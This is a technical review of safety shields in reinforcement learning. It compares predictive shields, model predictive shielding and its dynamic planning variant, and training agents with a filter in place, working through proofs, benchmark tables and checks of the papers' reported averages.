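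Jin and colleagues know that the agent can loop when N is too small, and rely on random actions to free it "at least eventually". But in the algorithm as written, the agent acts randomly only after the policy has failed a check. In the four-cell corridor with N = 0, the policy always passes the check in cell 2, so the agent always turns back, however large ε is.

Discarding the copy also contributes to these loops. An agent that kept learning from its real moves would soon lower its value for cell 1 and leave by the other exit. But what it learned would also make it slower to return to a gate that has just opened. A designer has to choose between these behaviours based on whether new obstacles are more likely to stay or go away.

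### Two changes with one parameter

Raising N lengthens both the safety check and the plan, and in the corridor the agent needs both. If the check covered two actions but the algorithm revised only the agent's own cell, moving left from cell 2 would still score 48 and moving right 47, so the agent would turn back. If the algorithm also revised the neighbouring cells but the check covered only one action, the policy would pass the check in cell 2, so no planning would happen there. Jin and colleagues did not vary the two separately on their grids.

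Work on safety lookahead alone suggests that the distinction matters in practice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) adapts a kind of shield that typically checks only one or a few steps ahead. The adapted shield estimates the probability that a whole multi-step behaviour, called an option, will finish safely. In simulated navigation tasks, it made training considerably safer, but task performance only matched that of the step-by-step shield.

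In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a network to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would get through the next H steps without a failure such as losing its balance. Longer horizons were better at preventing failures that build up over several steps, but they were harder to train and could make the robot too cautious in unfamiliar conditions. Ju and colleagues call one-step safety constraints "myopic" because they miss dangers, rather than because they make the agent miss rewards.

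### Letting the agent rank its actions

An older remedy, the ranked list of Alshiekh and colleagues, needs no simulation, and the replacement action still reflects what the agent has learned about reward. Jin and colleagues object that the designer has to fix the length of the list in advance. This objection is weak for an agent with a value table and five actions, because it can rank all five. The agent in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly takes the allowed action with the highest value in its table when its first choice is not allowed.

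The more serious problem is that the ranking comes from the same outdated table. In cell 1 of the corridor, the table gives 49 for leaving by the exit, 48 for stopping and 47 for moving right. Stopping ranks second because, during training, it only delayed the agent's exit by one step. When the shield rejects the exit, it picks stopping as the next safe action, and the agent stays there forever. Even the predictive shield with N = 0 does slightly better, because its simulation shows that stopping no longer leads to an exit.

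Ranking may still do well when the old values are mostly right, and it takes almost no computation. Jin and colleagues compared their shield only with one that always stops, the weakest alternative. Comparing it with a full ranking as well would have separated the improvement due to simulating ahead from the improvement due to consulting the table.

Alshiekh and colleagues' agents were still learning with the shield in place, which gave them a further advantage. When the shield rejected a proposal, an agent that ranked three actions could update the values of up to four actions in a single step. The three-action agent that found the best path on their 15-by-9 grid may therefore have owed its success as much to faster learning as to better replacement actions.

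Simple replacement can also be good enough. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. In such tasks the machine earns reward by staying near one position, which is usually also where it is safe, so a safe replacement action seldom takes it far from its goal. But in the grids of Jin and colleagues, the agent has to move away from the goal before it can reach it.

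## The case for a short search with a learned estimate of the long run

On the grids of Jin and colleagues, a search of one or two steps was enough because the agent's table already held good values for the cells further away. Banerjee and colleagues combine a short search with learned values in a shield called *dynamic model predictive shielding*. It extends *model predictive shielding*, an older method that finds safe actions by simulation and ignores reward.

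### Checking that the fallback would still work

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proposed the older method for machines whose motion can be simulated exactly. Computing every safe state in advance quickly becomes infeasible as the number of state variables grows, especially if the state also has to describe the obstacles. Bastani's shield instead checks only the state the agent is about to enter.

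The learned policy proposes an action, and the shield simulates it to find the next state. From there, the shield simulates the fallback policy for up to N steps, where N is the safety lookahead. If the fallback brings the machine to a state where it can stay safe forever, without passing through an unsafe state on the way, the next state is *recoverable* and the shield allows the action. Otherwise the machine takes the fallback's action.

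The fallback has two parts. A recovery policy is meant to bring the machine to a safe resting state, such as standing upright for a walking robot or hovering for a quadcopter. An equilibrium policy then keeps it there. Engineers can train the recovery policy with reinforcement learning and needn't prove that it always works, because the shield simulates it before relying on it.

The safety proof is by induction. The machine starts in a recoverable state, and every action that passes the check leads to another one. If an action fails the check, the machine follows the fallback, which is known to work from the current state. Computation per step grows in proportion to N. If time runs out, the shield can treat the state as unrecoverable, which is always safe.

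Bastani tested this with N = 100 on a simulated cart that had to move right while balancing a pole. The shield kept the pole within its limits, but the cart covered less distance than without a shield. When episodes lasted 1,000 steps instead of the 200 used in training, almost none of the states that the unshielded policy visited were safe, but the shielded cart still had no violations. With N = 0, the cart hardly moved because the shield kept it in the region around its resting states.

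### What a halt costs

Bastani writes that the shielded policy "must be safe, but may be suboptimal". The shield returns control to the learned policy as soon as it is safe to do so, so a running robot may only have to slow down for a moment. This works well if the danger passes or the learned policy chooses a different action. Neither happens in front of a fixed obstacle, so the robot stays stuck.

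The halts also affect what the agent learns. Banerjee and colleagues found that in many of their tests, model predictive shielding intervened more often as training went on. The learned policy explored less and headed more directly for the goal, so obstacles blocked it more often.

They measure the cost with recovery regret, which they define as an average over the states that the shielded agent visits:

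$$RR = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\Big[\mathbb{1}_{\text{shield}}(s)\,\big(V^*(s) - Q^*(s, a_{\text{rep}})\big)\Big]$$

V*(s) is the best return available from state s, and a_rep is the shield's replacement action. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 where the shield intervenes and 0 elsewhere, and the distribution ρ gives more weight to states that the agent visits early and often.

Because Q* assumes optimal behaviour after a single replacement, each halt seems to lose little return. Suppose the robot in the dock-and-detour example has a fallback of waiting in place, which earns a reward of 0. Waiting once only delays the return of 4.58 by one step, so the regret is 4.58 − 0.9 × 4.58 = 0.458. But a robot that keeps waiting loses the whole 4.58, which is the sum of a 0.458 loss at every step, discounted at 0.9. In general, the return lost through the shield's replacements is the recovery regret divided by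 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the lost return is 100 times the recovery regret.

### Searching for a better replacement

The dynamic version uses the same test to decide when to intervene, but a planner chooses the replacement. From the current state s₀, it looks for the sequence of actions that solves

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_n}\; \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i R(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n) \quad \text{subject to } s_0,\dots,s_n \text{ being recoverable.}$$

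The sum contains the simulated rewards of the first n steps, so n is the planning horizon. The last term is the agent's own estimate of the value of everything after that. The agent takes only the first action of the plan, and in the next state the learned policy can again propose an action. If the planner finds no plan, the agent uses the ordinary fallback.

The planner may only use recoverable states, so a bad value estimate can reduce the agent's reward but can't make it crash, as long as the simulation is accurate. Unlike Jin and colleagues' algorithm, the method sets the safety lookahead N and the planning horizon n separately.

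Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the last term with a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. The two routes look equally good within the planning horizon, but beyond it the right-hand route leads through a puddle, which lowers the reward. The planner still picks the left-hand route because the Q-values already reflect that lower reward.

The method uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one branch at a time. At each new state, the algorithm samples some actions, keeps those that lead to recoverable states, and takes their initial scores from the Q-function. It then follows the more promising branches, occasionally tries branches it has rarely explored, and updates the scores with the simulated rewards.

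The agent also learns from the planner. After each intervention, the training algorithm stores the rejected action with a large penalty, along with the replacement action and its actual result. This gives the policy examples of how to go round an obstacle, whereas the older method only shows it how to stop. As the policy improves, it should need the planner less. Its Q-function should also become more accurate, which improves the plans.

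### How much reward a plan can lose

The method comes with a bound on the loss from a single replacement. Let B be the largest error of the Q-function over the states that the agent can reach in n steps and the actions available in them. Let ε be the search error, the most by which the score of the planner's choice can fall short of the best available score.

1. A plan's score and its true value contain the same n rewards and differ only in the last term. They are therefore at most Bγⁿ apart.
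2. The true value of the chosen plan is at least its score minus Bγⁿ.
3. Its score is at least the score of the truly best plan minus ε.
4. The score of the truly best plan is at least its true value minus Bγⁿ.

Together these give

$$0 \;\le\; V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a_0) \;\le\; 2B\gamma^n + \varepsilon.$$

B counts twice because the estimate may be too high for the chosen plan and too low for the best one. The search error approaches zero as the planner samples more plans. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that recovery regret falls exponentially with the planning horizon.

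The bound does fall as the search gets longer, but it can fall very slowly. With γ = 0.99, γ⁵ is 0.95, so a five-step search reduces the bound by only 5 percent compared with no search. Halving it takes about 69 steps. At short horizons, the guarantee depends almost entirely on B, the accuracy of the learned estimate. With γ = 0.9, the bound halves in about 7 steps, but an agent with such a low discount factor gives little weight to distant rewards anyway.

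The bound also covers only one replacement. If the shield intervenes at every step, the losses can add up to 2Bγⁿ/(1 − γ), which is about 190B for γ = 0.99 and n = 5. Real losses may be far smaller than this worst case.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove a weaker bound for Q-functions whose error may grow as the agent moves away from its starting area. With γ = 0.99, increasing the horizon n from 1 to 5 steps lowers this bound by only about 0.1 percent, and halving it takes a horizon of about 168 steps.

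### Optimal compared with what

The proof compares the planner's choice with the best sequence of actions from the current state. Banerjee and colleagues define V* as the highest return the agent can achieve from that state and don't limit it to recoverable states, but the planner can only use recoverable states. If the best sequence leaves them, the planner can't choose it, and the third step of the derivation fails however long the search runs. The bound holds if V* is redefined as the highest return the agent can achieve within the recoverable states, but it then leaves out any return the agent loses by staying within them.

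Suppose a slow car has to cross a railway line that is wider than its braking distance, and a train will come in one minute. The car could easily cross in time, but its fallback is to brake to a halt, which on the line would leave it in the train's path. The states on the line are therefore unrecoverable, and whatever its planning horizon, the car waits for the train to pass. A fallback that drives off the line would solve the problem.

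Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) report what may be such a case in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. They tested a simulated one-legged robot that earns a bonus for each step it stays upright and a further reward for hopping forward. The fallback could stabilise the robot only near a standing posture. Their own shield, which has no planner, intervened at every step, and the robot earned exactly 1,000, the survival bonus for 1,000 steps. Model predictive shielding and its dynamic version also scored 1,000, so planning the replacements brought no extra reward. They conclude that performance depends critically on the quality of the fallback and the size of the region in which it provably works.

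### An imperfect estimate at the dock

The bound describes the worst case, and the planner can make the right choice with a much less accurate estimate. In the example of the dock and the detour, returning to the dock is worth exactly 0, so only the estimate for the detour can be wrong. The planner still takes the detour if it underestimates the value at the end of its search by less than the amounts below.

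| Planning horizon | True value after the search | Largest tolerable underestimate | Share of the true value that the estimate must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 5.09 | 18% |
| 2 | 8 | 5.65 | 29% |
| 3 | 10 | 6.28 | 37% |

At horizon 1, for instance, the detour scores −1 + 0.9 × (6.2 − e), where e is the size of the underestimate. This score is positive if e is below 5.09.

Searching further allows a larger absolute error in the estimate, as the bound suggests, because discounting shrinks the last term. But the estimate has to reach a larger share of the true value, because each extra step adds a certain loss of 1 to the score and the estimate has to outweigh all of these losses. An agent that has so far learned to expect a quarter of the true value everywhere takes the detour at horizon 1 but returns to the dock at horizons 2 and 3. At horizon 4 the search includes the reward of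 10 itself, so the estimate no longer matters.

A Q-function that has learned nothing yet, and so estimates zero, is too low at all three horizons.

### Thirteen benchmarks

Banerjee and colleagues compared the two methods on thirteen simulated tasks, five of which have static surroundings. In the other eight, the robot has to get past moving obstacles or through openings in circular walls that rotate around the goal. Each of these eight uses a robot that can accelerate in any direction ("free" in the table) or one that steers with two driven wheels. The hardest task, double-gates+, has two walls that are thicker than those in the other tasks, so the robot has less time to get through each opening.

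The planner had a horizon of 5. The table gives averages over five training runs, measured in ten test episodes at the end of each run.

| Task | Return: dynamic | Return: older method | Interventions: dynamic | Interventions: older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle beside the route | 32.7 | 8.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle on the route | 20.2 | −1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain car | 81.2 | 85.1 | 0 | 0 |
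| Road, one dimension | 22.7 | 22.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Road, two dimensions | 24.0 | 24.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving obstacles, free | 13.2 | −1.3 | 9.3 | 144.1 |
| One gate, free | 11.6 | 11.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Two gates, free | 12.7 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 28.3 |
| Double-gates+, free | 13.0 | −0.9 | 24.2 | 239.8 |
| Moving obstacles, wheels | 7.4 | 6.3 | 105.2 | 144.9 |
| One gate, wheels | 11.5 | 11.4 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| Two gates, wheels | 13.1 | 10.9 | 5.5 | 52.5 |
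| Double-gates+, wheels | 13.0 | 8.5 | 18.4 | 106.2 |

The dynamic method scored higher than the older method on nine tasks, the same on three and lower on one. On double-gates+ it reached 13.0 with both robots, against −0.9 and 8.5 for the older method. Most of the free robots trained with the older method never got past the first wall, because the shield pushed them back each time they tried. With a single gate the two methods barely differ, so the simple fallback is good enough in that case.

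Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. For the wheeled robot among moving obstacles, the returns differed by only 1.1, while the standard deviations across runs were 3.7 and 2.1. With an obstacle beside the route, the older method's runs varied widely, averaging 8.6 with a standard deviation of 47.9.

In the two static obstacle tasks, neither shield intervened in the final tests, yet the returns differ widely. The planner only acts when the shield rejects an action, so it can't have helped the robots in those tests. It must have helped earlier, by producing better examples during training. These two rows are therefore stronger evidence for training on the planner's actions than for planning at run time.

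In the mountain car task, an underpowered car has to get up a hill without falling off the other side of the valley. The older method scored 85.1 and the newer one 81.2, results that Banerjee and colleagues treat as comparable. The standard deviations they report, 1.8 and 0.3, suggest a real difference. Goodall and Belardinelli list the same two averages but give a standard error of 8.17 for the older method, which would make the gap negligible.

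Three other methods discourage unsafe actions during training but have no shield to block them. All three had negative average returns on the eight tasks with moving parts. But with a static obstacle on the route, two of them scored 33.0 and 34.1, well above the dynamic method's 20.2. These two averaged 0.9 and 6.4 safety violations per episode, so the dynamic method may have scored lower partly because it never violates safety.

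### Checking the averages

Some of the summary figures don't match these rows. For the eight tasks with moving parts, Banerjee and colleagues' text gives averages of 24.7 interventions per episode for the dynamic method and 124.1 for the older one, but the rows of their table average 21.3 and 90.4. Their headline claim of 76 percent fewer interventions agrees with the table. The figures in the text would give 80 percent.

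They also claim returns 29 percent higher than the older method's. Over all thirteen tasks, the average return is 21.3 for the dynamic method and 15.1 for the older one, a 41 percent improvement. The older method's average is 29 percent lower than the dynamic method's, so the claim may come from dividing the difference by the larger number, which would understate the improvement.

Neither percentage is very informative, since the tasks score on different scales. Mountain car alone provides almost a third of the dynamic method's total.

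### Before the estimate is any good

The planner depends most on its value estimate early in training, when the estimate is worst. Banerjee and colleagues looked at paths from the first half of training on double-gates+. The planner could already get the robot through a gate, because the benefit showed up within a few steps. After that, the Q-function often failed to guide it to the centre. One robot spent a long time trying to cross the second wall, then retreated and got stuck before it got through, although all of this behaviour was safe.

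These failures went away as training continued. Interventions became steadily rarer with the dynamic method, and by the end the robot followed a much better path through both gates. That improvement requires the agent to keep learning in the environment where it will operate. Banerjee and colleagues note that the planner can also be added to a policy trained another way. The planner would then use that policy's Q-function, including any errors caused by new obstacles.

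### Horizons of one, five and nine

Banerjee and colleagues repeated the training on double-gates+ with the free robot and planning horizons of 1, 5 and 9. With a horizon of 1, the agent earned much less reward and triggered the shield far more often. With a horizon of 9, it learned faster than with 5 but reached the same final performance.

The bound doesn't explain this pattern. If γ = 0.99 and B stays the same, the bound falls by about 4 percent between horizons 1 and 5 and by about another 4 percent between 5 and 9. In the experiment, extending the horizon from 1 to 5 made a large difference, but extending it from 5 to 9 made none in the end.

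A more likely reason is that the horizon affects what the agent learns. A planner that looks one step ahead relies almost immediately on the Q-function, which is little help in getting through the gate when untrained. The agent then sees few successes, so the Q-function stays poor. With five steps, the planner can sometimes find the way through by simulation, and the agent learns from those successes.

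On this reading, an agent needs a search of a few steps mainly to start learning. Once well trained, it might manage with a horizon of 1, as the robot at the dock does. Banerjee and colleagues didn't test this, because they trained a separate agent for each horizon. Varying the planner's horizon while keeping one trained Q-function would settle the question.

### The cost of searching

With ten candidate actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five actions and a billion of nine. Banerjee and colleagues measured how search effort grows in practice by counting how many states their planner had to expand before it had explored ten states at a given depth. The number rose roughly exponentially between depths 2 and 9.

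In their main experiments they fixed the budget instead, at 100 expansions with ten actions each, which gives 1,000 simulated states per plan. Running time then stays the same at any horizon, but a deeper search covers a smaller fraction of the possibilities. In the bound, a longer horizon reduces 2Bγⁿ and may increase ε. Each of the 1,000 states also needs its own safety check, which simulates the fallback for up to N steps.

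When the shield intervened, planning took 0.4 seconds per time step on average. Many robots need commands faster than that. The wheeled robot in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz, 2024), for example, gets a new command every 0.2 seconds. Banerjee and colleagues say that their code is unoptimised Python running on a single processor core, and that a faster language and more cores would shorten the planning time considerably.

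The agent also spends this planning time only when the shield rejects an action. At 0.4 seconds each, the 24.2 interventions on double-gates+ add about 10 seconds to an episode of up to 500 steps. The wheeled robot among moving obstacles has 105.2 interventions, which add about 42 seconds. But a robot can't spread this time evenly over the episode, because each delay comes when it is close to danger.

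### Random disturbances and unknown dynamics

Dynamic model predictive shielding needs an exact simulation in which every action has one certain result. Banerjee and colleagues expect that others can extend it to random disturbances, because the older method already has such extensions. One of these, *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019), samples possible futures to estimate whether the robot could still brake safely to a stop. A shield needs a great many samples to certify a very small risk this way.

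Goodall and Belardinelli's shield works without sampling. It learns how the machine moves from data, using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. For each of the next N steps, it then uses the model to compute a region that should contain the machine with high probability under the fallback. The shield allows the action if all these regions are safe and the last lies inside the fallback's safe set. It guarantees a minimum probability of staying safe only once the model has enough data, and there were some violations early in training.

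This shield hands control to the plain fallback without searching for a better replacement. It still roughly matched or beat the dynamic method on most of the ten tasks that Goodall and Belardinelli compared. In three of their four obstacle tasks it averaged 22.9, 4.7 and 15.5, against 20.2, 4.3 and 11.3 for the dynamic method, and in the other it scored 32.2 against 32.7. It had to handle noise and unknown dynamics, while Goodall and Belardinelli ran the dynamic method on noise-free versions of the tasks with an exact model.

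An agent can therefore learn to avoid trouble just by being stopped by a shield. However, the two agents used different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning. The error margins in the obstacle tasks are also wide. Within the older family, the dynamic version had the higher average in all four obstacle tasks. Its scores on the tasks shared with the 2024 benchmarks are nearly identical to the published ones, so they add little independent confirmation.

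*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) makes a more general objection to this family of methods. The shields need a representation of the safe states before they can plan a way back to them, and neither a longer search nor a better value estimate can supply that representation.

### Using the long-run estimate to tune the shield

Dawood and colleagues instead use a second learning agent, the supervisor, to tune a shield that plans a short stretch of motion at every step. The supervisor continually adjusts how much weight the shield gives to each nearby obstacle and to following the main agent's command. It receives a penalty if the robot collides or stands still for too long, so it learns which weights lead to trouble later, beyond the shield's short prediction.

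They tested it in simulated rooms with pillars and L-shaped walls, which easily trap a planner with a short horizon. In the harder rooms, a conventional shield with fixed weights had no collisions but reached the fewest goals of all the methods. The tuned shield reached more goals with almost no collisions.

To make this tuning possible, Dawood and colleagues turned the safety distance from a strict constraint into a cost. A wrong weight can therefore cause a crash, whereas a wrong Q-value in Banerjee and colleagues' method only leads to a worse route. In one test, Dawood and colleagues also gave the supervisor the goal's location and rewarded it for reaching the goal, and collisions increased. Banerjee and colleagues can give their planner the same information without that risk, because the planner only ranks actions that have already passed the safety check.

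## The case for training the agent with the shield in place

When the agent proposes an unsafe action, a planning shield looks for a better replacement. Oh and colleagues instead leave the shield unchanged and let the agent adapt to it. An agent that trains with the shield running learns what each of its proposals leads to, including those the shield replaces, so it can learn to propose better actions. They prove that under ideal conditions the agent reaches the highest return any safe policy can achieve. Many researchers had assumed that a strict shield must hinder learning and limit performance.

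### The maximal safe set and the perfect filter

The proof concerns tasks in which the probability of failure must be exactly zero. It starts from the maximal safe set, written Ω*, which is the largest set of states within which some policy can keep the agent safe forever, whatever the environment does. From any state outside Ω*, every policy has some chance of failing sooner or later. In a state s inside it, the safe actions are those that cannot lead out of the set:

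$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : \text{every possible next state lies in } \Omega^*\}$$

A *perfect filter* φ takes the action a that the agent proposes in state s and returns the action φ(s, a) that the agent carries out. If a is safe, the filter returns it unchanged. Otherwise, it may return any safe action, regardless of reward.

For example, the cart that can brake at no more than 3 m/s² needs v²/6 metres to stop from speed v, so Ω* consists of the states in which the wall is at least that far away. At 6 m/s, a perfect filter does not intervene until the cart is about 6 m from the wall. The more cautious of the two barrier shields for this cart began to brake at 12 m, so it was safe but not perfect.

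Like the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, the perfect filter checks only the next state. This is enough because every state in Ω* has at least one action that keeps the system in Ω*, so a safe action is always available. For the cart, the distance v²/6 covers the whole braking manoeuvre, however many time steps it takes.

### Why the filter costs nothing in the long run

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. In this *filtered decision process*, when the agent proposes action a in state s, the filter outputs the action φ(s, a). The agent then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and receives the reward for φ(s, a). The agent can propose any action without causing a failure, and it needs no information about the filter.

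The central claim, argued in three steps, is that the best return in the filtered process equals the best return any safe policy can achieve in the original process.

1. Take any safe policy. Within Ω* it proposes only safe actions, because any other action could lead to a state from which failure is possible. The filter passes these actions unchanged, so the policy earns the same return with the filter as without it. The best filtered return is therefore at least as high as the best safe return.
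2. Now take any policy at all and run it through the filter. Every action the agent carries out is safe, so the policy and the filter together amount to a safe policy. The best safe return is therefore at least as high as the best filtered return.
3. The two best returns must be equal, from every starting state in Ω*.

Oh and colleagues reach the same result by comparing the equations that define the best value V in each problem. Writing s′ for the state that follows the executed action, they show that

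$$\max_{a}\Big\{R(s,\varphi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big\}$$

As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones, so both equations take the maximum over the same options. Each equation has only one solution, so the two solutions are equal.

The result also holds for nearly optimal policies. If a policy's return is within ε of the best filtered return, it is also within ε of the best safe return, provided that the agent runs the policy through the same filter after training. The filtered process is an ordinary Markov decision process with fixed rules, so an algorithm that converges on such processes also converges on this one under the usual conditions, such as trying every relevant action often enough.

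The shield's choice of replacement makes no difference to the final return when the agent trains under the shield, because the agent can learn to propose actions that the shield has no need to replace. In the dock example, the robot learns that proposing to drive straight on only takes it back to its dock, so it proposes the detour instead. Likewise, a learning agent behind the ellipse could learn to command a sideways velocity, which the barrier shield allows.

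### Two tasks with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods. They used a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed target inside a square wall without touching the wall or any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle and must not cross the surrounding wall.

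The car's observations have 72 numbers in one task and 40 in the other, far too many to compute Ω* exactly. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates whether a state is safe, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter, like Bastani's shield, simulates the fallback for up to 100 steps after an action, and accepts the action if the car comes almost to a halt without a violation. A poor fallback makes this filter stricter than necessary but not unsafe.

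They trained the car with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, with each filter and without one. They ended an episode whenever the unfiltered car broke a safety rule. A fourth method, constrained policy optimisation, is designed to keep the average number of violations within a set limit. Each method had five training runs, of 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

No run with the rollout-based filter had a violation. The value-based filter let some through, but fewer than either method without a filter. On both tasks, the filtered agents' final returns matched or exceeded those of the other methods. Constrained policy optimisation earned much less within the budget of steps, but on Goal it caught up after longer training. On Circle, the car with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and reached a clearly higher return than all the others.

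That higher return does not follow from the theorem. A car without a filter can also use every safe policy, so its best possible return is at least as high. The unfiltered car must therefore have learned a worse policy than the best one available to it. Filtering probably helped by cutting out unproductive attempts, which is also how Oh and colleagues explain the faster learning.

Other experiments support this explanation. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, studied agents with incomplete information about their state. In a maze with traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it encountered the reward much more often. The effect was smaller in a task where the agent had to escape a faster robot, with the shield raising the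 success rate of random actions from about 1 percent to 8 percent.

The Safety Gymnasium results are only a mild test of long-run behaviour. The circle lies inside the wall, and the shortest route to the goal often misses the pillars, so the car seldom has to give up reward now to earn more later. The violation counts also leave out the training of the fallback and its safety network, which took 2 million steps, 20 times the budget for Goal. Oh and colleagues didn't test a car that trained without a filter and received one afterwards, which would have shown how much training with the filter contributes.

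### Shielding during training or only afterwards

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) did make that comparison in an older study, *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*. They built shields for five simulated systems, including an industrial oil pump and a bouncing ball that a player has to keep in motion. They call shielding during training "pre-shielding" and shielding only afterwards "post-shielding", although other researchers use these words for whether the shield acts before or after the agent chooses. Overall, agents trained with the shield did better than those shielded only afterwards.

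Brorholt and colleagues give their most detailed figures for a cruise control task, in which a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. They tried four ways of choosing the replacement action for a car that had trained without the shield.

| When the shield was added | How it chose replacements | Average cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | at random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
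| After training | to minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| After training | by the agent's own Q-values | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| After training | to minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| During training | – | 6,912 | – |

Choosing replacements to minimise cost, the closest of these to a planning shield, reduced the cost by 5 percent, while training under the shield reduced it by 39 percent. Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained without the shield may have learned an unsafe strategy that conflicts with it. A good replacement helps only while the shield is acting. Afterwards the agent returns to its old strategy and can steer the car back into the same conflict, which may be why interventions rose by 29 percent. This is one result on one task, and it isn't evidence against planners like that of Banerjee and colleagues, whose agent also learns from the replacements.

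A more recent experiment points to the same conclusion. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural-network filter and a neural-network task policy together. On a car-and-circle task, the agent earned an average return of 19.20, and all its episodes were safe. When the policy did not train through the filter, the average return fell to 8.96 and the share of safe episodes fell to 98.4 percent. The standard deviations of the returns over three runs were 0.71 and 5.21, so the gap is large but its size is uncertain. The filter also learned from different data in the second case, which may account for some of the gap.

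Training under the filter doesn't always help much. Zhang and colleagues also simulated a humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering a protected area. Their method kept it safe in 99.95 percent of 4,096 trials, with a return of 2,365. A walking policy trained without a filter, then combined with a simple barrier shield on its velocity command, was safe in 99.71 percent of trials, with a return of 2,362. That is about 12 unsafe trials instead of 2, with nearly the same return. The walking policy had learned to follow velocity commands in general, so the commands altered by the shield were probably similar to those it had trained on.

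An agent that trains under a shield also comes to depend on it. Carr and colleagues trained agents for 5,000 episodes on six tasks and counted the episodes with a violation. Agents that never had a shield averaged 3,153 such episodes during learning and 1,023 afterwards, while agents that always had one had none. When they suddenly switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes, the agents then averaged 1,867 during learning and 502 afterwards. Fading the shield out instead reduced these numbers to 27 and 5. The theorem likewise covers the learned policy only in combination with the filter.

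### Episodes that end too soon

In Refuel, one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, a time limit can cancel the benefit of training under a shield. A rover has to cross a 6-by-6 grid from one corner to another, avoiding an obstacle on the diagonal, and earns a reward of 10 on arrival. Every move uses energy, the battery holds 8 units, and the rover gets only noisy readings of its position and charge. The shield makes the rover turn back and recharge just before it could stray too far from a charging station. Because the outcome of each move is uncertain, the rover may need several attempts to get through.

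In very short episodes, the shielded rover never reached the goal. An unshielded rover did better because it risked running out of energy and often arrived in under 13 steps. This advantage faded as Carr and colleagues lengthened the episodes, and in long enough episodes the shielded rover converged towards an optimal policy.

The results from short episodes don't contradict the theorem, because it compares the filtered agent with safe policies, and the unshielded rover earned more reward only by breaking the safety rule. But the results do show that the length of training episodes matters a great deal. Carr and colleagues used no discounting, so only the end of the episode limited how far ahead rewards counted. A rover that always runs out of time before its second or third attempt cannot learn that recharging leads to more reward later.

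### Filters that are not perfect

The three-step proof also works for a filter that keeps the agent in a smaller safe set Ω, as long as it allows every action that stays in Ω. Training then leads to the best return available within Ω. More training cannot recover any extra return the agent could have earned by using the rest of Ω*. For example, the car that waits at the railway line because its fallback is to brake would still wait after a million training episodes. Goodall and Belardinelli's one-legged robot trained with its shield in place throughout and earned only the bonus for staying upright.

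Zhang and colleagues measured this loss in a system simple enough to have a known optimal solution. A mass moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay within 1 unit of the centre. The reward is highest 2 units from the centre, outside the safe region, so the best safe policy moves the mass to the edge of the region and stops it there.

| Controller | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
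| Known optimal controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| Agent trained through an exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| Agent trained through a learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| Learned filter, but the agent did not train through it | −230.45 | 97.5% |
| Agent trained through a cautious approximate filter | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Agent trained through a loose approximate filter | −187.46 | 0% |

With the exact filter, the agent came within 0.03 of the optimal return. This confirms the theorem more directly than the car experiments do, because the best filter and the best return are both known. The learned filter lowered the return only slightly more. The cautious filter lowered it by 22 even though the agent had trained with it, a bigger loss than leaving the learned filter out of training caused. Both approximate filters ignore the limit on acceleration. The loose one scored best only because it let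 the mass leave the safe region in every episode.

Zhang and colleagues apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to their own method, but they state that it gives no guarantee for the controller they deploy. Their filter only approximates a perfect one, so it can be too strict in some states and too permissive in others. An engineer who doesn't know Ω* can't see either error.

Even a filter that meets the conditions can slow learning. A shield can map many different unsafe proposals to the same safe action, so they all bring the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing*. Behind the disc or the ellipse, for example, the shield turns both of the commands (−4, 0) and (−1, 0) into a standstill. The second is much closer to being safe, but the agent gets no sign that it is an improvement. Aliasing doesn't change the best achievable return, but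 it gives the agent less information for finding it.

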